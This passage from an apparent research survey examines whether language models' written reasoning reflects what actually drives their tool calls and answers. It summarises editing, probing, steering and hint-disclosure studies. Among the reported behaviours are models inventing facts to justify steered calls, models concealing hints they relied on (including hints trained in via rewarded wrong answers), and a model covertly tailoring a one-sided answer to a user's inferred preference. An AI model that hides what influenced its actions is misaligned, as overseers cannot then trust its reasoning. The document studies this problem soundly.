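When a model reasons in ordinary prose, it is hard to say exactly how an edit to the reasoning should change the outcome. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the model first fills in a structure that completely determines the answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, each with a fixed weight. If a researcher flips one mark, addition gives the new grade. The other tasks use fact-checking questions, queries about a table, and step-by-step traces of a computer program.

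They tested twelve models and calculated two scores. The first, F_ID, is the share of items in which the model's answer matches its own unedited structure. This is consistency. The second, F_Strong, also requires the answer to match the structure after an edit. The difference,

Δ = F_ID − F_Strong,

measures how often apparent faithfulness fails once someone changes the structure. On three of the four tasks it averaged roughly 18 to 24 percentage points.

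The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did worst on program traces. Its output matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched the edited trace only 16% of the time, a gap of 58 points. The model could see the program and its input, so it could compute the output without the trace. In chemistry grading, where it needs the checklist to work out the score, its gap was only 13 points.

Eight of the models then had to finish with a tool call. Instead of adding up the grade itself, the model passed its marks to a tool as `tool([True, False, ...])`, and the tool did the arithmetic. The experiment now tested whether the arguments matched the edited checklist. For most combinations of model and task, the gap fell below 3 points. Two small models still had large gaps in chemistry grading, 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B.

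Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of calculating the answer internally. For program traces, however, they think the models had been bypassing the text and the tool format prevented this. Both explanations are plausible, but the test with the tool is also easier. The model only has to copy a list into an argument, much as the poker players in Wang's study had to repeat a tagged decision in JSON. A small gap also doesn't prove good performance, because a model that fails both before and after the edit has no gap either. For example, Llama-3.2 3B scored zero on both measures on the table task without a tool.

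Even so, the result applies directly to many real calls. When the reasoning contains the values a call needs, the model will probably copy them, including any that are wrong.

Models generally followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that fixed one, which is discouraging for people who hope to correct an agent by editing its reasoning. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers could only make corrections on items the model had got wrong, which are likely to be harder. Instructions to trust the edits did not help consistently. Telling Qwen-3 8B to treat the edited structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" raised its strong score from 0.52 to 0.63 in chemistry grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact-checking.

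*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, tests counterfactual edits to the reasoning of agents that use tools. It compares answers given with visible reasoning, with edited reasoning, and with no visible reasoning. It measures groundedness, or whether a fixed body of evidence supports the agent's final answer. An effect on groundedness would concern how the agent uses its evidence, and would not settle whether the reasoning shaped the tool call that retrieved that evidence.

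### Reasoning moved from one decision to another

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* made a cruder swap than the ones between file histories, which changed one fact at a time. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Then they made the model choose a move immediately.

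Across 396 such mismatches, the model gave the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of that reasoning the researchers used. The move that belonged to the actual prompt got 0.13 to 0.17. The prompt still had some influence. Even when the researchers used about 90% of the transplanted reasoning, the model's first choice matched it in only 69% of cases, compared with 98.5% when prompt and reasoning agreed.

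The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at various points and inserted a one-sentence claim that its second choice was the correct move. The model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the first choice in 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the claim's content.

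The same study includes a truncation test whose results at first seem to conflict with the results above. The researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 places per decision and asked the model for a move each time. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing after 49% of the reasoning. When the reasoning explicitly stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled already, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

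These results are compatible. The second half of the reasoning was unnecessary for the choice of move, but different text in its place could still have changed that choice. The model seems to have settled on a move before announcing it, but not all the reasoning was rationalisation. The probability of the eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter, so in many cases the choice formed while the model was writing.

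Replacing a model's reasoning can also improve its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a robot-control model that writes out reasoning before it moves. The robot succeeded in 11.5% of attempts when the model reasoned from a corrupted instruction, and in 59.3% when the researchers left the instruction corrupted but inserted the correct reasoning.

A strong response to inserted text is not always desirable. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave a model plausible arguments for the wrong action in 400 choices from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The original model took the wrong action 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% after it was trained to judge actions. The trained model looks less faithful on a simple measure of causal dependence, but it is better at rejecting bad arguments. This is a problem for training methods that reward dependence on reasoning,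 such as the one in *Why2Speak* (2026).

### From a changed call to an explanation

If changing the reasoning also changes the call, the reasoning can affect the call, but the experiment doesn't show what affected the reasoning. If the developer's Celsius sample led the model to argue for Celsius, and the model sent "celsius" because of that argument, the call would pass the test for causal dependence, but a reader would still not learn about the sample.

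*Thought Branches* (2025) studied hints that changed a model's answer although the reasoning never mentioned them. The hints influenced the reasoning a little at a time, and the influence persisted after the researchers removed the hint. The reasoning can therefore pass a hint's effect on to the answer without disclosing the hint. Mouseli and Moayedi's swaps of file histories cannot detect such influences, because they changed only a fact that the reasoning was likely to discuss.

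An unchanged answer is no easier to interpret. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent that made no tool calls, then let it continue. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematical ones. These percentages are approximate at best, because the paper gives its sample as 500 queries in one place and 30 traces in another. Khanzadeh takes the unchanged answers as proof that the reasoning did not determine them. But he also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in later steps, and in those cases the answer may have depended on the corrected text. The grid-world experiments avoided this ambiguity by requiring an immediate move, which also gave the model no chance to reconsider.

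How much a model depends on its reasoning also varies with the task. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) altered internal activations to estimate the reasoning's share of influence on the answer. This share was close to zero for many question-answering items but as high as 0.56 for some logic problems. The file-lock task favours dependence on reasoning because the agent has to combine several events to know which files it may move, and the models have only eight or nine billion parameters. Korbak and colleagues expect models to need written working for this kind of problem, though a larger model can do more without it. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore probably measured more dependence than one would find in a frontier model making a single simple call.

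Edited reasoning may also contain text that the model might never have written. Changing one step can make the passage contradict itself, and the model may respond to the contradiction. *Thought Branches* avoids this problem by resampling. It removes a sentence, lets the model write its own continuation many times, and compares the resulting answers. The model tended to write statements of a plan again after they were removed, but when they did disappear, the effects were large. This fits the finding that the file-lock agents acted on their plans.

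Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, estimated how much editing the text can overstate a model's reliance on its written steps. Their model, Qwen3-4B, followed a chain of two to six made-up facts and wrote down each step. In one test they changed the name in a written step. In the other they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at that step with activations from a run in which the name was different. Both changes implied the same new answer, which the model gave after 88.2% of the text edits and 76.9% of the activation changes. The difference was largest, about 20 percentage points, for the shortest chains. It may be because a model can reread an edited transcript and work out a new answer from it, even if it had not relied on that step the first time.

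## Studies that read and change internal activations

Editing the reasoning can show that the text influences a call, but not whether the model was already likely to make that call before it wrote anything. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, which are the vectors (lists of numbers) that each layer computes for each token and that later layers use.

### Probes and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a fact or a coming decision from that vector. Esakkiraja and colleagues, who produced the "play baby Shark" call described earlier, used a logistic probe:

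ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights learned from examples, and ŷ is the estimated probability that the model will call a tool. The probe predicts a call when ŷ is at least 0.5. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with a tool call than to a random example without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

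A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. *Steering* tests for an effect by adding a chosen direction to the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations over examples where the model called a tool (μ₊) and over examples where it did not (μ₋), and took the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

The original activation is h, and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away.

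### A decision readable before the first word

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, reason and act on two sets of prompts. One was When2Call, and the other mixed BFCL requests that a listed function could handle with requests that none could. The researchers trained separate probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning.

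Before either model wrote anything, the AUROC for reading its decision from activations at the best layer was above 0.90 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and rose to almost 1 by the end. The decision read at the start matched the decision read at the end more than 80% of the time, and the decision read at the end almost always matched what the model did.

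The 80% figure should be compared with always guessing "tool", which would probably match more than half the time because a tool call is the right action in about 57% of When2Call examples. The figure also means that up to a fifth of the early readings could change during the reasoning. In a supplementary test on a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, early agreement was lower.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty or checking as the model starts reasoning. It may instead reflect where the model stores information. Their probe reads one token at a time, and the token at the 5% mark may carry little information about the decision even if earlier tokens still carry it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that single-token probes performed near chance inside long passages of reasoning, while probes that pooled many tokens could predict the model's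 eventual answer.

### Pushing the model towards a call or away from one

The researchers tested steering on 100 held-out examples in each direction. They steered towards a call in examples where the model had declined to make one, and away from a call where it had made one. The table gives the share of examples in which the model's decision flipped at the strongest setting, α = 12 (or 30 for GLM on BFCL, where the activations were larger).

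| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

At the weakest setting, the rates ranged from 3% to 29%. As a control, the researchers added a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. This flipped no decisions, so a general disturbance of the model doesn't explain the effect.

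In four of the eight settings, the model's decision did not change on most examples, even under the strongest steering. In all eight settings, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer on average for the examples where steering changed the decision than for those where it didn't, often about twice as long. This suggests that steering worked best on decisions the model was less settled on to begin with.

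In the "play baby Shark" case, the probe had estimated the probability of a call at only 0.16. The steered text began with the same objection as the unsteered text, that the request was about playing music and not about volume. It reached the call to the volume function only after some speculation.

Two explanations fit this transcript. The push may have determined the tool call at the outset, and the model may then have written text to justify it. Or the push may have changed the text slightly at every token until it recommended the call, and the model may then have called the tool because of that recommendation.

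Steering to suppress the tool call produced longer reasoning that expressed doubts about the request. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the probe put the probability of a call at 0.9992. Without steering, the model reasoned for five sentences and made the call. With steering, it wrote nearly three times as much, questioned whether the city needed a state, and asked the user for more details. For a query about the weather in Quintana Roo, steering produced similar doubts and made the reasoning more than three times as long, but the model still made the original call.

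GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified how each steered response differed from the unsteered one, using six categories. The table shows totals for the flipped examples on which they agreed, across both steered models and both benchmarks.

| Change in the reasoning | Calls induced (161) | Calls suppressed (88) |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support: invents facts, default values or user intent | 108 | 4 |
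| Constraint override: notes an obstacle, then dismisses it | 48 | 0 |
| Seamless divergence: argues fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |
| Inflated deliberation: hedges and re-evaluates much more | 0 | 29 |
| Decision instability: argues one way, then another | 4 | 32 |
| No meaningful difference | 0 | 0 |

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises the changed decision. That is accurate for induced calls, where 156 of the 161 texts invented support or dismissed an obstacle. But the experiment made this outcome likely. The induced calls all came from examples where the model had originally declined to make a call, often because no tool fitted or some information was missing. Reasoning that ends in a call under those conditions has to invent or ignore something, whether the model decided before writing the text or while writing it. When calls were suppressed,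 the reasoning mostly showed hesitation, and a model can always find some reason for caution.

### What an early probe may be reading

A probe can score well before the reasoning begins either because the model's choice is already fixed or because the prompt makes the outcome easy to guess. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so a probe could predict the outcome from that alone. The two halves of the BFCL set come from separate collections, one with suitable functions and one without, so a probe could also score well there by detecting whether the functions suit the request.

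One safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier given only the text. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such comparison. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made one for tool choice in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. A sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector, was given only the user's request and identified the right tool about as well as the language model's activations did. The activations may therefore reflect the topic of the request more than a choice of tool.

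*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on six models predicted whether a task needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, before the model produced any output. A task counted as needing a tool if the model failed it in separate runs without tools. The probe therefore predicted how hard the task would be for that model, which may not match whether the model decides to call a tool.

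### When the push arrives

Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to try to show that the early signal causes the tool call. They computed their vector from activations before the reasoning, but applied it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so it affected every reasoning token and the tokens that opened the call. The resulting flips between calling and not calling a tool show that the direction affects calling, but they do not show that the model made the decision before it began reasoning.

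Another result makes the second account of the "baby Shark" transcript more plausible. Qwen3-4B was harder to steer when it answered without reasoning. At the strongest setting, steering induced a call in 29% of When2Call examples without reasoning and 62% with it, and suppressed a call in 18% without reasoning and 49% with it. If the reasoning only justified a choice the model had already made, it should not have made that choice easier to change. Either the reasoning text carried part of the effect, or the extra tokens gave the steering vector more chances to act.

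In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of timing by changing activations only at the last token of the prompt. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They computed the average difference in layer 24 activations over 300 pairs. On 200 other pairs, adding the average difference to "discuss" prompts produced a tool call every time, and subtracting it from "write" prompts removed every call.

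The same vector also worked in long customer-service dialogues with 16 to 43 tools, though less reliably. It caused tool calls on 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text, and suppressed 36.7% of calls. A random vector of equal size changed almost nothing. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in seven models.

This is much better evidence for a cause that operates before the call. However, Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, so there was no text for the cause to bypass. The experiment doesn't show whether the same intervention would still affect the call after several hundred tokens of reasoning.

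They trace the signal to the part of the prompt that shows the format of a tool call, which creates a strong tendency to make a call whenever the user sets a task. With neutral wording, the average probability of a call was 0.85. Verbs such as "discuss" lowered it to 0.004, while verbs such as "write" mostly left it unchanged. If reasoning models share this tendency, written reasoning that explains a call by the user's needs would omit one of the call's causes.

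Wu and colleagues steered which tool a model calls, whereas the studies above concern whether it calls one at all. As in those studies, they made a single change to the activations at the last prompt token, and the model wrote no reasoning, here because the prompt had already started the answer and the tool's name came next. Across eight models, the call switched to the chosen target in 56% to 78% of tool pairs. It never switched between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`. After a switch, the model sometimes adapted the arguments, turning "Tokyo" for the weather tool into "weather in Tokyo" for a search tool. It did much the same when the researchers supplied the new tool's name themselves, so the arguments probably followed from the name. Attempts to directly steer an argument's value failed.

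An early signal for calling therefore says little about why a model sent "celsius", or why it sent a volume of 100.

### A decision that forms late

*Why2Speak* reports the opposite pattern from Esakkiraja and colleagues. In its task, an assistant follows a conversation among several people and must decide whether to speak now, for example to correct a factual error, or stay silent. This is the same choice between acting and holding back that a model faces when deciding whether to call a tool. Speaking is right at about 13% of the decision points.

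The model, Qwen3-8B, reasoned before deciding. A probe just before the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. Probes 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning scored similarly, between 0.64 and 0.68, but a probe at the end scored 0.976.

The researchers compared examples only within the same type of situation, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising how an example had been built. They also chose the layer without looking at the test data. When they fine-tuned the model to answer without reasoning, the same kind of probe at the same place in the prompt scored 0.997. This shows that a decision can be encoded at that position, although in the reasoning model it mostly wasn't.

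The late jump is harder to interpret because the text usually contains the decision by the end of the reasoning, so the probe may only be detecting what is already written. The flat scores in the middle come from single-token probes, which Boppana and colleagues found unreliable inside long reasoning. The result also depends on the prompts. The activations did contain a modest early signal beyond the text when the prompts were full conversations rather than versions shortened to about three lines.

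A test that edited the reasoning text suggests that decisions depend partly on it. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of this change came from breaking the format, but the first half of the real reasoning left 12.6 percentage points more decisions unchanged than the filler did.

The study then asked whether reinforcement learning could increase this dependence. One reward paid for a correct decision. The other added a bonus:

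r = 1[correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The first factor is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 otherwise, and dep is 1 if the full reasoning led to a different decision from the truncated reasoning. Neither reward changed how early the decision became readable, and neither clearly improved the decisions. The dependence on content was 12.6 points before training. After training, it ranged from −7.0 to 11.0 over three runs with the plain reward and from 6.3 to 11.0 over three runs with the bonus.

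The filler test shows that a model can earn the bonus by reacting to the loss of its usual format, without relying more on the content of its reasoning. The training algorithm also learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt, and in about 15 of every 16 groups, all the attempts earned the same reward. A separate run reduced that share to about 3 in 16, but performance still did not improve.

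The model's stated reason for speaking matched the dataset's label in 37.8% of cases before training, 42.5% after training with the plain reward and 47.4% after training with the bonus. The measures of faithfulness did not change. Even the apparent improvement in the stated reasons is uncertain, because two people who labelled a sample of them agreed with each other only 38.3% of the time.

### Easy questions and hard ones

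Difficulty probably explains much of the difference between the early and late decisions. Boppana and colleagues tested how well the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, could be predicted at each stage of their reasoning on multiple-choice questions. They compared a probe that read the models' activations with a monitor that read only the text.

On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe could identify the answer long before it appeared in the text. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe showed over 90% confidence in one answer from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor gained accuracy together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on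 MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two tests was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

Some of the hesitation in the written reasoning was genuine, even on the easy exam. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about twice as common per step in answers where the probe's confidence fluctuated as in those where it stayed high.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found the same dependence on the task in five smaller models that had no special training to reason. Before the reasoning began, a probe could predict with an AUROC of at least 0.988 whether the model would find an anachronism in a sentence. For logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped accuracy most, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88. Steering flipped many answers. Sometimes the model reached the new answer through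 invented facts, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In other cases the written reasoning still supported the original answer, so steering must have changed the answer without going through that reasoning.

Like Esakkiraja and colleagues, Cox and colleagues applied their push to the activations at every token the model wrote, and they acknowledge that it may have acted directly on the final answer. On GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, their push had a negligible effect compared with a random one. They suspect that reasoning models form their answers largely in the text.

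An early probe should therefore do better on a single weather call than on a late call in a long plan.

### Knowing that a tool is needed

An early signal can also be correct without determining whether the model calls a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* gave each model every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once. It then trained two probes on the activations, one to predict whether a tool was necessary and one to predict whether the model would call one. The models chose whether to call a tool at their first output token, with no reasoning beforehand.

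Both signals were often readable, though need was harder to read for factual questions than for arithmetic, where the length of a sum is visible in the question. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular at the last token in the late layers, where the model produces its next word. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the cosine between them was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Tracing individual questions showed that most errors occurred when the need probe was right but the model did not act accordingly.

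The researchers call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, because a trained probe can extract a pattern that the model itself never uses. The perpendicular directions are also less surprising given that the models' calls often failed to match their needs, which meant the probes for calls and needs were trained on different labels. The need probe can still help correct calls from outside the model. When the researchers forced or blocked calls according to this probe, the mismatch between calls and needs for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

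So a model might correctly write that a sum is too hard for it but call the calculator for another reason, such as the default that Gong and colleagues describe.

A model's tool call can also fail to match its reasoning because of an error made after the reasoning is written. When Sun and colleagues told models to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model said it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

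### Readable early, yet dependent on the text

It might seem that a call which a probe can predict before the reasoning cannot depend on the reasoning. That doesn't follow. Let h₀ be the activations just before the reasoning, R the reasoning and A the call. Then

p(A | h₀) = Σ_R p(R | h₀) × p(A | R, h₀)

The sum runs over all the passages the model might write. Suppose a weather query leads the model to write a passage recommending the weather function 98% of the time, and that the model always does what its passage recommends. A probe on the early activations could then predict the call about 98% of the time by predicting what the model will write, even though the call depends entirely on the text. Probe accuracy is measured on text the model normally writes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the text were different, which is what the editing experiments test.

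Cox and colleagues could predict models' answers to questions about anachronisms almost perfectly from their activations before the models wrote any reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 14% of the answers, but substituting reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed 52% to 78%. The models therefore had an answer before they wrote, but often changed it when the reasoning argued against it. This fits the file-lock experiments, in which agents usually followed reasoning transplanted from a different history.

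Sun and colleagues use a probe to read the model's activations before it writes anything. They then start the response with a sentence that matches the probe's result, such as "I need to use a tool for this question," and the model continues from there. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The activations already contained the information, but the model did not act on it without the written sentence.

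A two-step experiment could show how much of the effect of early steering passes through the written reasoning. Researchers would steer the model only at the last token of the prompt, let it reason and act, and then paste the resulting reasoning into a run with no steering. If the unsteered model made the same call, the text would have been enough to transmit the effect. If it returned to its original choice, the steering must have affected the call at least partly by another route. Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues ran this test, though the latter propose a related one that stops the steering before the final answer.

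## Tests that plant an influence and look for it in the reasoning

Nobody would expect a model to report that researchers had altered its activations. An influence in the prompt is different, because the model can read it and could mention it. Tests of disclosure therefore plant a cue there that should have no bearing on the task. Researchers ask a question without the cue, ask it again with the cue, and keep the cases in which the answer moved to the one the cue favours. Then they check whether the reasoning in those cases reports the cue:

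disclosure rate = (cases where the cue changed the answer and the reasoning reports it) / (cases where the cue changed the answer)

Counting only changed answers makes sense, since a model that ignored the cue has no influence to disclose. But some answers change for other reasons, such as random variation between runs. If one of these changes is to the favoured answer, the test wrongly records an undisclosed influence.

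### Hints in exam questions

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They biased models towards particular answers, for instance by making the positions of the answers in a prompt's worked examples follow a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the bias. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that the reasoning in this design stays roughly the same while the answer changes, which rules out a simple chain from question to reasoning to answer.

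In 2025 Anthropic applied the method to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another was made-up metadata containing the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

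Anthropic also tested how training affects disclosure. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems raised Claude's disclosure rate at first, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. A further experiment rewarded wrong answers that matched planted hints. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. The reward depended only on the answer, so the models lost no reward by leaving the hint out of their reasoning.

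*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer than R1. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* used the same cases to compare classifiers. The table gives the disclosure rate for each hint according to two of those classifiers: a single judge model (Claude Sonnet 4) and a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models.

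| What the hint told the model | Judge model | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata tags list this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

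The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to determine whether the model's answer depended on the hint. Most of the reasoning evidently mentioned the professor, but the classifiers gave different results on whether the model also acknowledged relying on the professor.

By the judge model's count, overall rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The ranking of models is no more reliable than the ranking of hints, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by the judge's count and first by that of the keywords and panel.

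DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the rate Anthropic found. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as disclosure, and possible updates to the model. Disclosure rates therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so neither figure is a general measure of R1's honesty.

By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the difference as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one answer and gave the models no reason to discuss the hint in the final answer. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of the disclosures.

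### The same cue in a message or a tool result

An agent can be influenced by the user's question and also by the emails, files and search results that its tools return. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location of an influence changes what the model discloses. Their dataset, FACE-Eval, contains 5,000 samples with a cue about the user's preferences and 100 controls without one.

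In one scenario, a resident of Greene County, Ohio, plans to speak at a meeting about resettling 200 Afghan refugees and asks which arguments to mention. The resident doesn't say which side they are on, but a cue indicates it. An explicit cue is a short summary of the person's preference. An implicit cue is material from which the model must infer the preference, such as old messages in which the user asks about tutoring refugees and calls the abandonment of Afghan allies sickening. The researchers put the same cue either in the user's message or in a tool result. Other scenarios involve preferences about ethics, equality and trust in authority, or the user's level of expertise.

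A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each model's reasoning without the answer and decided whether it stated an intention to tailor the response to the preference. Separately, it read the answer without the reasoning and decided whether the answer took the preferred side. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the answer took a stance and the same model had not committed to one without the cue. They then computed three rates:

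- **Cue-following rate (CFR)**: the share of cued answers that follow the preference.
- **Verbalised commitment rate (VCR)**: among the answers that follow the preference, the share whose reasoning states the decision to tailor the response.
- **Unverbalised adoption rate (UAR)**: the share of all cued answers that follow the preference without such a statement in the reasoning.

The third rate follows from the other two:

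UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

Suppose a model gives 200 cued answers, 100 of which follow the preference, and in 40 of those 100 it states in its reasoning that it decided to tailor the answer. Then CFR is 0.5 and VCR is 0.4, so UAR is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. This is the share of all cued answers, 60 out of 200, that followed the preference without the model stating that decision.

VCR requires more than disclosure in the sense used so far. If the reasoning notes the user's sympathy for refugees but never states a decision to write for that side, it counts as a failure.

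The study covers 15 open-weight models from eight families, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. On all 15, VCR was lower when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from the user, whether the cue was explicit or implicit. With explicit and implicit cues pooled, the difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. VCR was also lower for implicit cues than for explicit ones on every model, wherever the cue appeared.

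The 0.77 figure overstates the practical problem because OLMo's answers seldom followed cues in tool results, so its reasoning had few influences to leave out. Measured by UAR, the difference between tool results and user messages still had the same sign on all 15 models but ranged only from 0.03 to 0.21.

Another weakness is that the study counts an answer as following the cue if it lands on the preferred side. Since each preference has only two sides, some answers will land there by chance. In those cases, a model that ignored the tool result would have made no decision to follow the cue that it could report. These chance matches lower VCR most where genuine cue-following is rarest, which may account for part of OLMo's large gap.

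The researchers ruled out the explanation that tool results merely look different from ordinary messages. They put tags around the explicit cue in the user's message so that it resembled a retrieved profile, and UAR was still higher for the tool result on 14 of the 15 models. They leave open whether training makes models treat tool results differently, whether models just tend to report them differently, or whether the phrasing affects the judge.

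The refugee scenario is an example of unverbalised adoption. The cue given to GPT-OSS-120B was a set of old messages returned by a tool. In its reasoning, the model planned to be "balanced" and listed both benefits and likely concerns, but its answer was a one-sided kit for supporting the grant, including a closing line urging the board to vote yes. The model mentioned neither the preference nor the messages in its reasoning. It did cite "other places like Cleveland" as evidence, and one of the messages was about refugees starting businesses in Cleveland, but a reader would need the whole transcript to make that connection.

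Instructions did not reliably help. A system prompt instructing models to attribute all relevant information to its source and state how it shaped the answer narrowed the UAR gap between tool results and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen 3.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B, the gap narrowed mostly because unverbalised adoption of cues in user messages, which had been the lower rate, rose. Another prompt, which told models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning, changed the gap by at most 0.07 on any model and did not close it on any of them.

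Raising reasoning effort reduced unverbalised adoption in every condition for both GPT-OSS models, almost entirely because VCR rose, but produced no clear reduction for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gema and colleagues cannot tell whether the longer GPT-OSS reasoning contained more real disclosure or just more stock phrases that the judge could count as disclosure. A second judge model reproduced the main patterns but gave every model a higher VCR, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

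FACE-Eval measures what a model discloses when it writes an answer after a tool call, not why it made the call. The researchers wrote the call themselves. In the refugee scenario, the model continued from a transcript in which it appeared to have already called `get_notable_user_messages` and received a result. Models might also omit influences from their reasoning when they choose their next action, so an email returned by one tool could affect a later call without being mentioned. Showing this would require a different experiment.

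### Cues that change the tool call

Researchers have found plenty of irrelevant features that change which tool a model calls. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models lists of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services. They ran every query five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once. An unbiased model would choose each tool, and each position in the list, a fifth of the time. The distance from that ideal is

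δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|

where P_i is the share of calls that go to tool i, or to position i, and K is the number of tools. With five tools, δ is 0 for perfectly even choices and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same one.

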